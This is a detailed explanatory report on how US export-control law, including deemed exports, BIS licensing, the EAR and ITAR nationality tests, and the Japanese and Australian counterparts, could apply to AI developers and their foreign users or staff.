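Because civil liability is strict, a developer could break the law without knowing that an answer was controlled or that its reader was foreign. In 2016, BIS made explicit that someone who uses a password to obtain controlled technology without a required licence is liable even if they did not know the technology was controlled. Criminal penalties are for wilful violations. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

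Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, and one of them is an unlicensed export. If BIS counted each such export as a violation, the developer could face about $110 million in fines a year at the unadjusted maximum, for 365 violations. BIS would probably demand less from a company that reported its mistakes and had a serious compliance programme, since its enforcement guidelines give credit for both. Still, strict liability gives a developer a reason to refuse doubtful questions, or to exclude foreigners altogether, even when the expected harm is small.

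### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS clear authority to regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then no longer need to show that the user had received technology or source code.

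The bill's definition covers access from anywhere other than the item's physical location and does not mention a border, so it could cover a foreign student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia. It includes negligent as well as deliberate access, although the bill would not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability. The bill would not itself require anyone to get a licence. BIS would still have to write the rules and keep the relevant committees of Congress informed.

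The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons. Congress Docket's tracking page, also titled *Remote Access Security Act*, dates the last action on the House bill to 13 January 2026. The bill appears not to have moved since, so it is not law.

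Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the office of McCormick, a Senate sponsor, said only that the existing statute does not "explicitly" address remote access.

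### Controlling the chips instead

In November 2026 BIS restricted some remote computing without calling access an export. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires a licence to export the chips, or transfer them abroad, if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

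Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, scores nearly 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work across a network must count their chips together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites.

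The rule can apply long after a chip has left the United States. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require this because its 2016 definitions treat a new use or user within the same foreign country as a transfer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

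The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the rule as narrowing the cloud exemption without fully overturning BIS's earlier position. The rule appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, since using them to serve a Chinese customer involves no export of the chip. It also does nothing about someone who needs only a few answers, such as a terrorist asking a model about a toxin, because that would use a tiny fraction of one chip. The approach therefore works for companies training large models but not for screening individual users.

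### Licensing and free speech

Requiring a licence before someone may share information restricts speech in advance. American courts call this a prior restraint and are usually suspicious of it under the First Amendment. The most relevant cases are from the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software.

In *Karn v. Department of State*, the engineer Philip Karn challenged a decision that let him export a printed book containing encryption source code freely but required a licence for a disk with the same code. A federal district court rejected his claim in 1996. It assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was controlling it because of what it could do, not because of the ideas in it. The court therefore applied a less demanding test, which the controls passed. In 1997, after responsibility for most encryption exports had moved to the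 Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the free-speech question.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and discuss it with other researchers. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, two of three appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that applicants had no firm deadline for a final decision, and that judicial review was inadequate. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003.

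The law professor Peter Junger wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate what code does if the restriction serves a substantial interest and addresses a real harm. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the controls met this test, because the rules had changed in this case too.

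These cases left no lasting appeals ruling on whether the encryption controls were constitutional. BIS's 2016 rule kept the distinction Karn had challenged, so the EAR don't cover encryption source code in a printed book but can cover an electronic copy. Courts have been more willing to support controls on military information. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), an appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to the conviction of an engineer who had tried to send technical data to China.

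An AI model's answer could get stronger First Amendment protection than the encryption programs did. The courts could treat the encryption controls as limits on a tool because a computer can run source code directly, but a written explanation of virology has an effect only by informing a person. The government could reply that detailed weapons instructions are dangerous enough to restrict, and its case would be stronger for those than for general biology. The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so this objection doesn't apply to a developer that chooses to vet its users. If the government ordered the vetting, it would be legally safer to publish the criteria, set a deadline for decisions and let rejected users appeal to a court.

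## Deciding who counts as foreign, and for which country

Before sharing a controlled document, an exporter has to work out whether the reader is a foreign person and, if so, which country to look up on BIS's chart. Regulators have used birthplace, citizenship, place of work and source of income to decide who gets access, and these can give different answers for the same person. For example, a scientist born in Tehran may hold a Canadian passport, work in Boston and be paid partly by a university in Shanghai.

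### Citizenship and residency under the EAR

According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed-export rule covers tourists, diplomats and airline staff as well as students and employees. Protected persons are exempt, including refugees and people granted political asylum. An Iranian engineer with asylum can therefore read a controlled manual without a licence, while an Iranian colleague on a work visa may need one.

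The exemption for green-card holders dates from the 1994 change that wrote the rule into the EAR. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), the reasoning seems to have been that permanent residents had made a commitment to the United States and would probably not go home. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, objected that permanent residents never have to become citizens and can travel to and from their home country without anyone monitoring what they take. Citizens can also travel unmonitored, so the objection applies to almost any rule based on legal status.

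For everyone else, BIS goes by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In a set of questions and answers, BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Her employer needs a licence to share technology with her only if exporting that technology to the UK would require one. If she later becomes a British citizen and keeps her Indian passport, BIS still treats her as British.

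The order in which someone acquired their citizenships can therefore change the result. Suppose two engineers are both citizens of Canada and Iran. One grew up as an Iranian citizen and later became Canadian, so BIS treats her as Canadian. The other grew up as a Canadian citizen and later became Iranian, so BIS treats him as Iranian, even though the two may have equally close ties to both countries.

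The EAR do not define permanent residency in a foreign country. Under the deemed-export rule, an Indian engineer in London with a permanent right to stay counts as British, but an Indian colleague on a temporary work visa counts as Indian, and an American employer may struggle to tell which status a foreign document confers. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, four commenters raised problems with the deemed-export rule, particularly the difficulty of determining permanent residency. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but found the problem too complex to solve in the 2016 rule.

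If a person's status is unclear, the employer can ask BIS to decide where the person's "stronger ties" lie. BIS then considers the person's family, work and finances. This test covers much more than a passport check, but BIS uses it only as a fallback.

### The country-of-birth proposal

The inspector general wanted a stricter test. The 2004 report's main example was a person born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen. BIS treated this person as Canadian even if they kept their Iranian citizenship, and most exports to Canada needed no licence. If the same person had come straight from Iran on a work visa, the employer would have had to apply for a licence, and the government would have examined their background.

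The report recommended that BIS require a licence whenever a foreign employee or visitor was born in a country for which the technology was controlled, whatever citizenship the person had acquired since. The State Department had made a similar suggestion in 1998, warning that nationals of countries that sponsored terrorism might travel on European passports. BIS could not tell the inspector general whether it had ever replied.

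The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department laboratory, worried that the proposal would affect Americans born abroad. The inspector general answered that it would not, because they were no longer foreign nationals, but that it would cover a Libyan who had become a British citizen. Such a person would have needed a licence even if he had left Libya as a child.

BIS asked for public comments in March 2005 and received 311, more than half of them from universities. Almost all the comments that addressed country of birth opposed using it. COGR (2004), an association of research universities, had already warned of discriminatory treatment and extra work. Companies added that collecting birthplaces might break privacy and anti-discrimination laws in the United States and abroad. Many commenters also complained that the inspector general had produced no evidence that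 the change would improve security.

In May 2006, BIS dropped the idea of classifying people by country of birth. The Commerce Department (2006) reasoned that people declare an affiliation with a country by choosing to become citizens or permanent residents, which birthplace doesn't show because it isn't chosen. It added that many people have ethnic ties to a country but no loyalty to its government.

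This is a good argument against using birthplace, but a weaker one for using only the most recent citizenship. Someone who keeps an old passport may also be expressing an affiliation, which doesn't count under the most-recent test. In its licence guidelines, BIS does tell applicants to state the person's birthplace, along with every citizenship and foreign permanent residency the person holds. But officials see this information only if the person's most recent status already makes a licence necessary. They would never see the Iranian-born Canadian's file if the technology could go to Canada without a licence.

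### Every citizenship under the ITAR

The State Department counts more countries. Under the ITAR, releasing technical data to a foreign person is treated as an export to every country where that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". The two engineers with Canadian and Iranian passports would each count as both Canadian and Iranian. Past citizenship counts even if the person gave it up decades ago, but past permanent residency does not.

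The wording does not mention birthplace, but the University of Pittsburgh's guide *Deemed Exports* says the State Department considers it. Birthplace is often good evidence of a person's first citizenship, which may explain the difference, but it can mislead. For example, a child born in Tehran to French diplomats may never have been an Iranian citizen.

The State Department (2022) proposed that a former citizenship should no longer automatically make a release an export to that country. The law firm Wilson Sonsini used the example of a Haitian citizen who becomes Canadian. This person counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Haitian under the ITAR. The proposal would have let the person count as just Canadian under the ITAR too, but only after renouncing Haitian citizenship. Some governments make it very hard to renounce citizenship, so two people with equally weak ties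 to their old countries might still have been treated differently.

The State Department does not appear to have adopted this change. In February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still had the old wording in the matching rule on releases outside the United States.

### Substantive contacts

The State Department has been more flexible about people who work for foreign companies. Suppose an American manufacturer has permission to send missile data to an Australian company, and some of that company's engineers are also citizens of other countries. Under the older policy, those other nationalities created a separate licensing requirement. Companies complained about the burden and about conflicts with human rights laws in their own countries, and the department changed the policy in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011).

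The result was section 126.18 of the ITAR. It lets a foreign company, government or international organization that already has permission to receive unclassified technical data share it with regular employees of other nationalities without asking the State Department about each one. The employer must have effective procedures to prevent the data from being diverted. It can either rely on a security clearance from the host country's government, or have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions, such as China and Iran.

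The eCFR's current *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* gives examples of substantive contacts, including regular travel to a restricted country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, a home or business relationships there, and a salary from there. Nationality alone does not prevent access, but if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most heavily restricted countries, the employer must presume a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

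The State Department said in 2011 that it did not intend to exclude people just because they had relatives in a restricted country or had travelled there. An employee who visits her mother in Shanghai every year could therefore pass, but if her mother were a government official, the employer would have to look more closely. The DDTC, the State Department office that administers the ITAR, describes the test as a "discretionary standard", so two employers could reasonably reach different decisions about the same person.

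A second exemption in the same section still depends on nationality. Employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can receive the data without this screening if they meet conditions such as signing a non-disclosure agreement. The contacts test is for employers whose local laws prevent them from using that exemption. A British employee with a second salary from a Chinese company might qualify by nationality at one company and fail the contacts test at another.

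One commenter on the State Department's draft of the 2011 rule wanted to keep the stricter nationality rule and cited three prosecuted engineers, Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied in the final rule that all three were naturalized US citizens, so the nationality rule would not have stopped them, and that all three would have failed the contacts test. The first point is strong, but the second relies partly on hindsight, because an employer usually learns of travel and contacts from the employee, and a spy has reason to hide them.

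Section 126.18 applies to foreign employers, so it does not help an American AI company with its own foreign staff. Just Security proposes that AI companies borrow the idea when they vet employees. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists. Those who question unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face a stricter contacts review.

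This approach would be harder to apply to customers. The State Department limited the section 126.18 exemption to regular employees because employers have their own reasons to screen them carefully and bear more legal responsibility for them. It refused to extend the exemption to universities and excluded most temporary contractors. A company that sells access to an AI model has a much weaker relationship with its subscribers than these organizations have with their people, and few subscribers would accept questions about their relatives and travel.

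### Listed organizations and their subsidiaries

Some tests depend on whom a person works for. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies, universities, individuals and other parties that the government considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. An exporter usually needs a licence to send a listed party items subject to the EAR, sometimes even items that could otherwise go to its country without one. BIS also has a Military End-User List, which names organizations with links to certain foreign armed forces.

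The lists let BIS single out one university without restricting everyone in its country. But a listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. Until 2025, BIS did not apply the restrictions to a subsidiary that was "legally distinct" from its listed parent. BIS still expected exporters to watch for signs that the parent would get the goods, but it set no ownership threshold for them to check.

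BIS closed much of this gap at the end of September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule. The rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Indirect ownership counted, and exporters had to add together the shares of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of a laboratory and another owned 25%, the rule covered the laboratory because their combined share was 55%, even though neither company controlled it alone.

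If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied to the subsidiary, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that BIS modelled the rule on one the Treasury Department has long used for economic sanctions.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for all countries on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the older "legally distinct" standard still applies. BIS gave no reason for the extension and said it would consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking. An AI company that built its customer checks around the 50% rule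 in October 2025 would have been stricter than the law required a month later, and the law might require the same checks again in January 2027.

A listing mainly restricts dealings with the organization. A former student of a listed university is not a listed party, and on the ordinary reading, neither is a researcher who only receives a grant from one. But if the researcher collects controlled information on the university's behalf and the supplier knows this, the supplier would probably be exporting to the university. The supplier would need to know the terms of the grant as well as the name of the funder to judge the risk.

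### Where the parent company is based

A headquarters test classifies companies by where they are based, so it doesn't require a list of names. BIS used such a test in the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted permanent staff of companies based in the United States and 18 other places. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on chips in data centres also uses one, applied to both the customer and its ultimate parent company.

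The EAR ordinarily classifies companies by where they are incorporated. A Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware counts as a US person, so giving it controlled technology is not in itself a deemed export. The 50% rule would not have changed this, because it applied only to non-US companies. However, a headquarters test that follows ownership up to the ultimate parent would cover the subsidiary.

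The two affiliation tests also cover different companies. A Chinese start-up with no listed owner fails a headquarters test, but the 50% rule would not affect it. Conversely, suppose two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 25% of a laboratory in France, and a French company owns the remaining 45%. The 50% rule would cover the laboratory because listed companies own 55% of it in total, but it would pass a headquarters test if its ultimate parent counts as French.

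A headquarters test is easy to apply to a large company that publishes its accounts, but harder to apply to a firm that hides its owners behind a chain of shell companies. A provider also can't apply it to a customer who opens a personal account without naming an employer.

### Japan and Australia

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee found in 2007 that American allies did not license deemed exports the way the United States did. Japan and Australia have since tightened their rules on sharing technology within their own borders, in very different ways.

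Under Japan's export-control law, someone in Japan who gives controlled technology to a non-resident may need permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Foreigners generally became residents after six months in Japan, or sooner if they took a job there, and sharing technology with them then needed no permission. This applied even to visiting researchers paid by a foreign government.

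Since May 2022 the ministry has also required permission for releases to residents who are under strong foreign influence. This covers people who work for a foreign government or company under a contract such as an employment agreement, people who get a large share of their income from a foreign government, and people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions. The ministry's guidance defines a large share as 25% or more of annual income. A laboratory would therefore need permission to share controlled technology with a researcher who earns 6 million yen a year if 2 million of it (33%) comes from a foreign government.

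The rule applies to Japanese citizens as well as foreigners. It exempts some people with two employers, for instance where they have agreed that the Japanese employer's instructions take priority. Laboratories rely heavily on people to declare their own contracts and income, so the rule, like the contacts test, works less well on people who are dishonest.

Australia's approach is closer to the American one. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign. The law also exempts people from the United States and the United Kingdom, Australia's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, and from about 25 other countries on a government list, including Canada, Germany and Japan. The offences took effect in September 2024, but penalties applied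 only after a six-month transition.

Under the EAR, an employer must compare each piece of technology with the chart entry for the person's country. An Australian employer can often stop once it knows the person is from an exempt country. An AI provider could easily copy the Australian approach, since it would need only one list. But the provider would initially treat people from all unlisted countries alike, whether a country was running a weapons programme or had simply not been added to the list. A citizen of an exempt country who worked for a hostile government would also pass the check, which is the case Japan's rule is meant to cover.

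### Five people under four tests

The table applies four of these tests to five people. In the EAR and ITAR cases, all five are in the United States, and the information is unpublished and controlled under those rules. The EAR technology would need a licence for export to China or Iran but not to Canada or the UK. In the case of Japan's rule, all five have lived in Japan for more than six months. The listed university and the military supplier are Chinese. The other three people have no foreign income and study or work at organizations based in the country where they live. The headquarters test excludes anyone whose employer, or the employer's ultimate parent, is based in a country under a US arms embargo.

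| Person | EAR | ITAR | Japan's 2022 rule | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | Foreign, counts as Chinese; needs a licence | Foreign, counts as Chinese; needs a licence, which the State Department would normally refuse | No permission needed | Passes |
| Iranian-born Canadian citizen | Foreign, counts as Canadian; no licence needed | Foreign, counts as Canadian and, if ever an Iranian citizen, Iranian; needs authorization | No permission needed | Passes |
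| Chinese citizen with a green card | Not foreign | Not foreign | No permission needed | Passes |
| British postdoc with funding from a listed university | Foreign, counts as British; no licence needed unless the information is for the university | Foreign, counts as British; needs authorization | Permission needed if the university is the postdoc's employer, or if its money counts as government funding and reaches 25% of income | Fails only if the university counts as the employer |
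| US citizen working for a foreign military supplier | Not foreign, but giving the information to the supplier is an export | Not foreign, but giving the information to the supplier is an export, and so is performing a defence service for it | Permission probably needed because of the employment contract | Fails |

Both sets of American rules require a licence for the student but not for the supplier's employee, at least until the information reaches the supplier. Japan's rule and the headquarters test do the reverse, giving the student access and restricting the employee. American law has other ways to deal with the employee, including the EAR's ban on US persons supporting certain weapons programmes, but these depend on what the employee does with the information.

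The green-card holder is the only one of the five who passes every test. This person has the same citizenship as the student and may have the same family and former teachers. The EAR and the ITAR treat the two differently because of an immigration decision, which the government may have made for reasons unrelated to technology, such as marriage to an American.

The case of the Iranian-born Canadian shows most clearly how the Commerce and State Departments disagree. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department counts every country where the person has been a citizen, which makes sense if the concern is that a former government could put pressure on someone through relatives or property. But past citizenship is a rough measure of that risk, since a former citizen may have lost all contact with the country. The substantive contacts test checks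 for such ties directly.

The postdoc is the hardest case because the answer depends on how much influence the funding gives the university. A grant with no conditions might give it little, while a contract that obliges the postdoc to return and report every result gives it a great deal. Japan tries to measure this influence with an income threshold. A citizenship check shows only that the postdoc is British, and a headquarters test may identify only the American laboratory where the postdoc works.

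Even if an AI company combined the four tests, it would still have to decide which kind of tie worries it. If it reviewed everyone flagged by any of the tests, the Chinese student, the Canadian, the postdoc and the American would all need review, and only the green-card holder would get immediate access. If it reviewed only people flagged by all four, it would review nobody. A headquarters test suits a company trying to stop a foreign competitor from copying its model through a corporate account, while a contacts review is better suited to vetting an employee who can copy the weights. Neither would help much in identifying a lone attacker with no foreign ties, and whether any of the four tests predicts danger is a separate question.

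## Licensing one person: application, review and conditions

Suppose a chip company in Oregon hires Chen, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, to help design processor cores. The company's unpublished design methods fall under entry 3E002 of the Commerce Control List, and sending them to China would require a licence. The company can employ Chen and give her other work straight away, but it needs permission from BIS before showing her the methods.

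### Looking for an exception

A licence exception lets an exporter go ahead without applying for a licence if the transaction meets certain conditions. BIS's *License Exceptions* (2023), the part of the EAR that contains them, includes TSR ("technology and software under restriction"), the obvious one for an employer to check. TSR covers certain technology that BIS controls only for national security reasons, if the recipient's country is on an approved list and the recipient promises in writing not to pass the technology on without permission. An Indian colleague might be able to see the design methods after signing such a promise.

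China is not on the TSR list, and Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Chen's employer therefore has to apply for a licence.

An employer that relies on the wrong exception has made an unlicensed export. BIS has seen universities make this mistake, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Two had misused an exception called TMP, which allows some temporary exports if the items come back within a year.

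### What the employer sends

The company applies through BIS's website. Each application can name only one foreign person, so a company hiring ten Chinese engineers for the same team would have to file ten. BIS sends back any application that names more than one person. Each must include copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorization, along with a résumé, a letter of explanation and a technology control plan, which sets out how the company will keep the technology from unauthorized people.

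The letter describes the job and the technology, including the control-list entry, the address where Chen will work, the products she will work on and how she will learn the methods, for example by reading documents or talking to colleagues. It also explains what the company hopes to gain from her work and whether comparable technology is available abroad. BIS wants a specific purpose and gives "for research purposes" as an example of an inadequate answer. The form also asks for the transaction's value in dollars, but the company can enter $1.

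The résumé lists Chen's education, jobs, publications and any military service, and has to explain any gaps. It also includes ties to the United States, such as family or property. BIS uses this information to judge the risk that the technology will reach someone else.

Most of this information comes from Chen and her employer, but BIS also has a unit that gathers information about foreign parties from other sources, including intelligence agencies. In fiscal year 2023 the unit supplied information on 629 licence applications, less than 2% of the total, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

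### Who reviews it

A BIS licensing officer first checks that the application is complete and that the names and addresses are genuine. The officer then confirms that the technology matches its control-list entry, that the stated purpose is plausible for the industry, and that the recipient is not barred from receiving the technology. BIS's enforcement staff can recommend approval or refusal. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and a senior licensing officer checks the result.

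BIS's policy is to approve a deemed export if there is no "unacceptable risk" of diversion to unauthorized uses or users and the employer accepts the conditions. BIS also considers its policy on the technology. An older version of BIS's instructions, *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*, explicitly required that this policy allow approval for the person's home country. An excellent résumé might therefore not help Chen if BIS did not want China to have the technology at all.

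The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General tested whether officers follow these steps by reviewing a sample of 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved for China between October 2017 and September 2022 (*BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian*, 2024). The auditors, who reviewed files and interviewed officers, found none that BIS had approved contrary to the regulations. This is good evidence that officers follow the procedure, but the auditors did not investigate what recipients later did with the technology.

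### How long it takes

A 1995 executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, sets the time limits. BIS has nine days for its initial check, after which it can refer the application to the other departments. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee of assistant secretaries. In fiscal year 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 went to the senior committee.

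BIS is supposed to decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The 90-day count pauses in only a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

The table shows how applications have fared. The figures for all countries come mainly from BIS's 2023 report and its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The China figures come from officials' testimony to Congress, which David Shepardson covered for Reuters and Sumaira FH also quoted in *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (2023).

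| Period | Applications | Number | Outcome | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | All countries | Not given | Not given | About 40 days |
| Fiscal year 2022 | China | Not given | 69.9% approved | About 77 days |
| Calendar year 2022 | China, including deemed exports | 5,064 | About 26% denied or returned | Not given |
| Fiscal year 2023 | All countries | 37,943 | 85% approved, 13% returned, 2% denied | 38 days |
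| Calendar year 2024 | All countries | Not given | Not given | 60 days |
| Calendar year 2025 | All countries | About 30,500 | Not given | 62 days |

These figures combine applications for people like Chen with applications to ship machinery and chemicals. The latest separate deemed-export statistics that BIS lists cover 2018 to 2022, so the newer totals don't show which nationalities account for most deemed-export applications or whether those applications take longer than applications to ship goods. China accounted for about 13% of the applications of all kinds that BIS decided between fiscal years 2018 and 2022.

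The approval rate is also a poor guide to Chen's chances. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. "Returned" means BIS sent the application back without a decision, which can happen because of a paperwork mistake. BIS would return an application that named two engineers, even if it would have approved both of them.

Exporters who answered the CSIS survey reported far longer waits than BIS's 38-day average for 2023, although the sample was skewed towards semiconductors. Licensing for Chinese staff had also slowed earlier, during the first Trump administration. Luna Lin's *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the wait had grown from a few weeks to as much as six to eight months.

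BIS and its critics in Congress disagree about the recent figures. In a July 2026 letter to BIS's leadership, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) contrasts the 62-day average for 2025 with 38 days in 2023, cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, and blames major delays on the loss of roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's staff. BIS compares the 62 days with 60 in 2024 and says a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in 2025.

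Most of the increase in the average had happened by 2024, so the recent staff losses cannot explain all of it. But the average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so if BIS held 1,000 applications indefinitely, they would not raise it. Chen can't see the methods while her application is pending.

### Conditions on the licence

If BIS approves the application, the licence comes with conditions. Chen must certify in writing that she understands them and will not pass the technology on without any permission the EAR require. The company must set up compliance procedures and tell BIS once a year whether her job or immigration status has changed. The approval lasts only as long as she has a valid visa and permission to work.

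BIS can add technical limits. The older guidelines include a sample set for chip designers that would have restricted someone like Chen in several ways:

- The company could share only the minimum she needed for the job in the application.
- She could not receive chip technology more advanced than the 65-nanometre generation.
- She could not learn how to design or make certain lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, or work on chips hardened against radiation.
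- The company had to monitor her use of powerful computers to ensure that she used them only for work.
- The licence lasted two years at most.

The sample also barred access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for neural networks, which underlie today's AI models. The 65-nanometre limit is now very old, but these conditions show that BIS can set precise limits within a field. An engineer could check a document against most of them before giving it to Chen.

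### When the person's situation changes

If Chen gets a green card, the company no longer needs the licence. It sends BIS a copy of the card, and BIS stops requiring yearly reports. If her visa expires, the company can't keep relying on the licence just because she has applied for a new visa. BIS says employers often report "no change" when the documents on file have expired, which can lead to a violation.

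A new role at the same company may also need approval. If Chen moves from designing processor cores to a project that uses other controlled technology, the old licence doesn't cover that technology. BIS asks employers to list planned moves between sites in the original application. A transfer to a laboratory in another country may require further permission.

If Chen leaves, the company must tell BIS and give her reason and next employer if it knows them. A new American employer would need its own licence to show her its controlled methods. BIS can't take back her knowledge of the first company's methods, so it relies on her written promise and the threat of prosecution.

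### The general licence of September 2024

Reviewing each engineer separately causes serious problems when BIS adds a technology to the control list, because foreign staff may already be working on it. In September 2024 BIS placed new controls on technologies including quantum computing and advanced chips. If it had applied the usual procedure to existing staff, companies might have had to take people off their projects while waiting for licences.

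BIS (2024) avoided this in the rule that introduced the controls. For most of the new items, foreign staff who already had access could keep it, including access to later versions of the same technology. BIS also issued a general licence, which authorizes everyone who meets its terms without an individual application. For two technologies, the licence has separate terms for citizens of China, Russia and other countries on two of BIS's restricted lists.

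One part covers gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. Citizens of the restricted countries could keep working on this technology if their company already employed them on 6 September 2024. A Chinese engineer who joined a week later would need an individual licence. The part on quantum technology also covers new recruits. Neither part covers people whom BIS's other rules prohibit from receiving the technology.

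BIS gave quantum researchers more freedom because it thought American companies depended heavily on foreign expertise in the field. Important work was happening in many countries, and specialists were scarce worldwide. BIS asked the public what would happen if it later removed the general licence and applied the normal rule.

eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* (current in June 2026) still requires employers to send BIS a yearly report with all the information about the person that a licence application would contain. If the person leaves, the employer has 30 days to report it. The government therefore gets much the same file on a quantum engineer as on Chen, but the file may arrive up to 13 months after the engineer first saw the technology, which is plenty of time to steal it.

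The general licence is also much more lenient than BIS's policy on exports. If a company applied to send the same quantum technology to China, BIS would start from a presumption of denial. BIS evidently thought a Chinese researcher in an American laboratory was a smaller risk than a shipment to China, or that losing the researcher would do more harm.

BIS had gone even further in October 2022, when it left deemed exports out of its new licensing requirement for exports of advanced computing and chip-making technology to China. Companies could therefore show the technology to Chinese staff without a licence under the new control. Chen still needs a licence because her employer's methods come under an older national security control. BIS relied partly on companies' own safeguards to prevent leaks. The inspector general objected that BIS had no programme to assess whether those safeguards worked,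 but did not dispute the exclusion. In August 2024 BIS agreed with a recommendation to do more to reduce the risk of leaks.

### Technology control plans

A technology control plan is the main set of safeguards inside a company. BIS's guidance gives six elements, according to Just Security. Chen's employer might put them into practice as follows:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior manager has the authority to stop a project that breaks the rules |
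| Physical security | Only authorized staff can open the laboratory where the team works |
| Information security | Chen's account opens the folders her licence covers and no others |
| Personnel screening | The company checks immigration status and government lists before giving anyone access |
| Training | Chen's colleagues learn what they can and can't discuss with her |
| Self-evaluation | An auditor regularly compares access records with the licence |

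The plan also has to keep the methods from other foreign staff. BIS's license for Chen does not cover a colleague from Russia, so she could cause a breach by explaining her work to him.

Some breaches are easy to find if the company keeps good records. An access log might show that Chen opened a folder not covered by her licence, or an audit might show that the company kept sharing technology with her after her visa expired. A breach in conversation over lunch leaves no record, and the company may never hear about it unless someone reports it.

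BIS depends heavily on organizations to report their own violations. In 2023 it clarified that if an organization deliberately chose not to disclose a significant possible violation, it would treat that as an aggravating factor when setting penalties. Export Compliance Daily reported that some universities that made disclosures created systems to track foreign nationals' access to controlled technology. This suggests their earlier tracking was inadequate, so they may have missed other breaches.

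The government has often done little to check for itself whether employers obey the conditions on deemed-export licences. GAO found in 2002 that Commerce needed a programme to monitor this, and in 2011 it found that there still wasn't one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) reports that a senior BIS official said the department had since carried out the 2002 recommendation, but the inspector general did not verify this. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on how recipients were using exports. Nearly all were visits after a shipment, which are much less useful for finding out what an engineer has told someone than for finding a missing machine.

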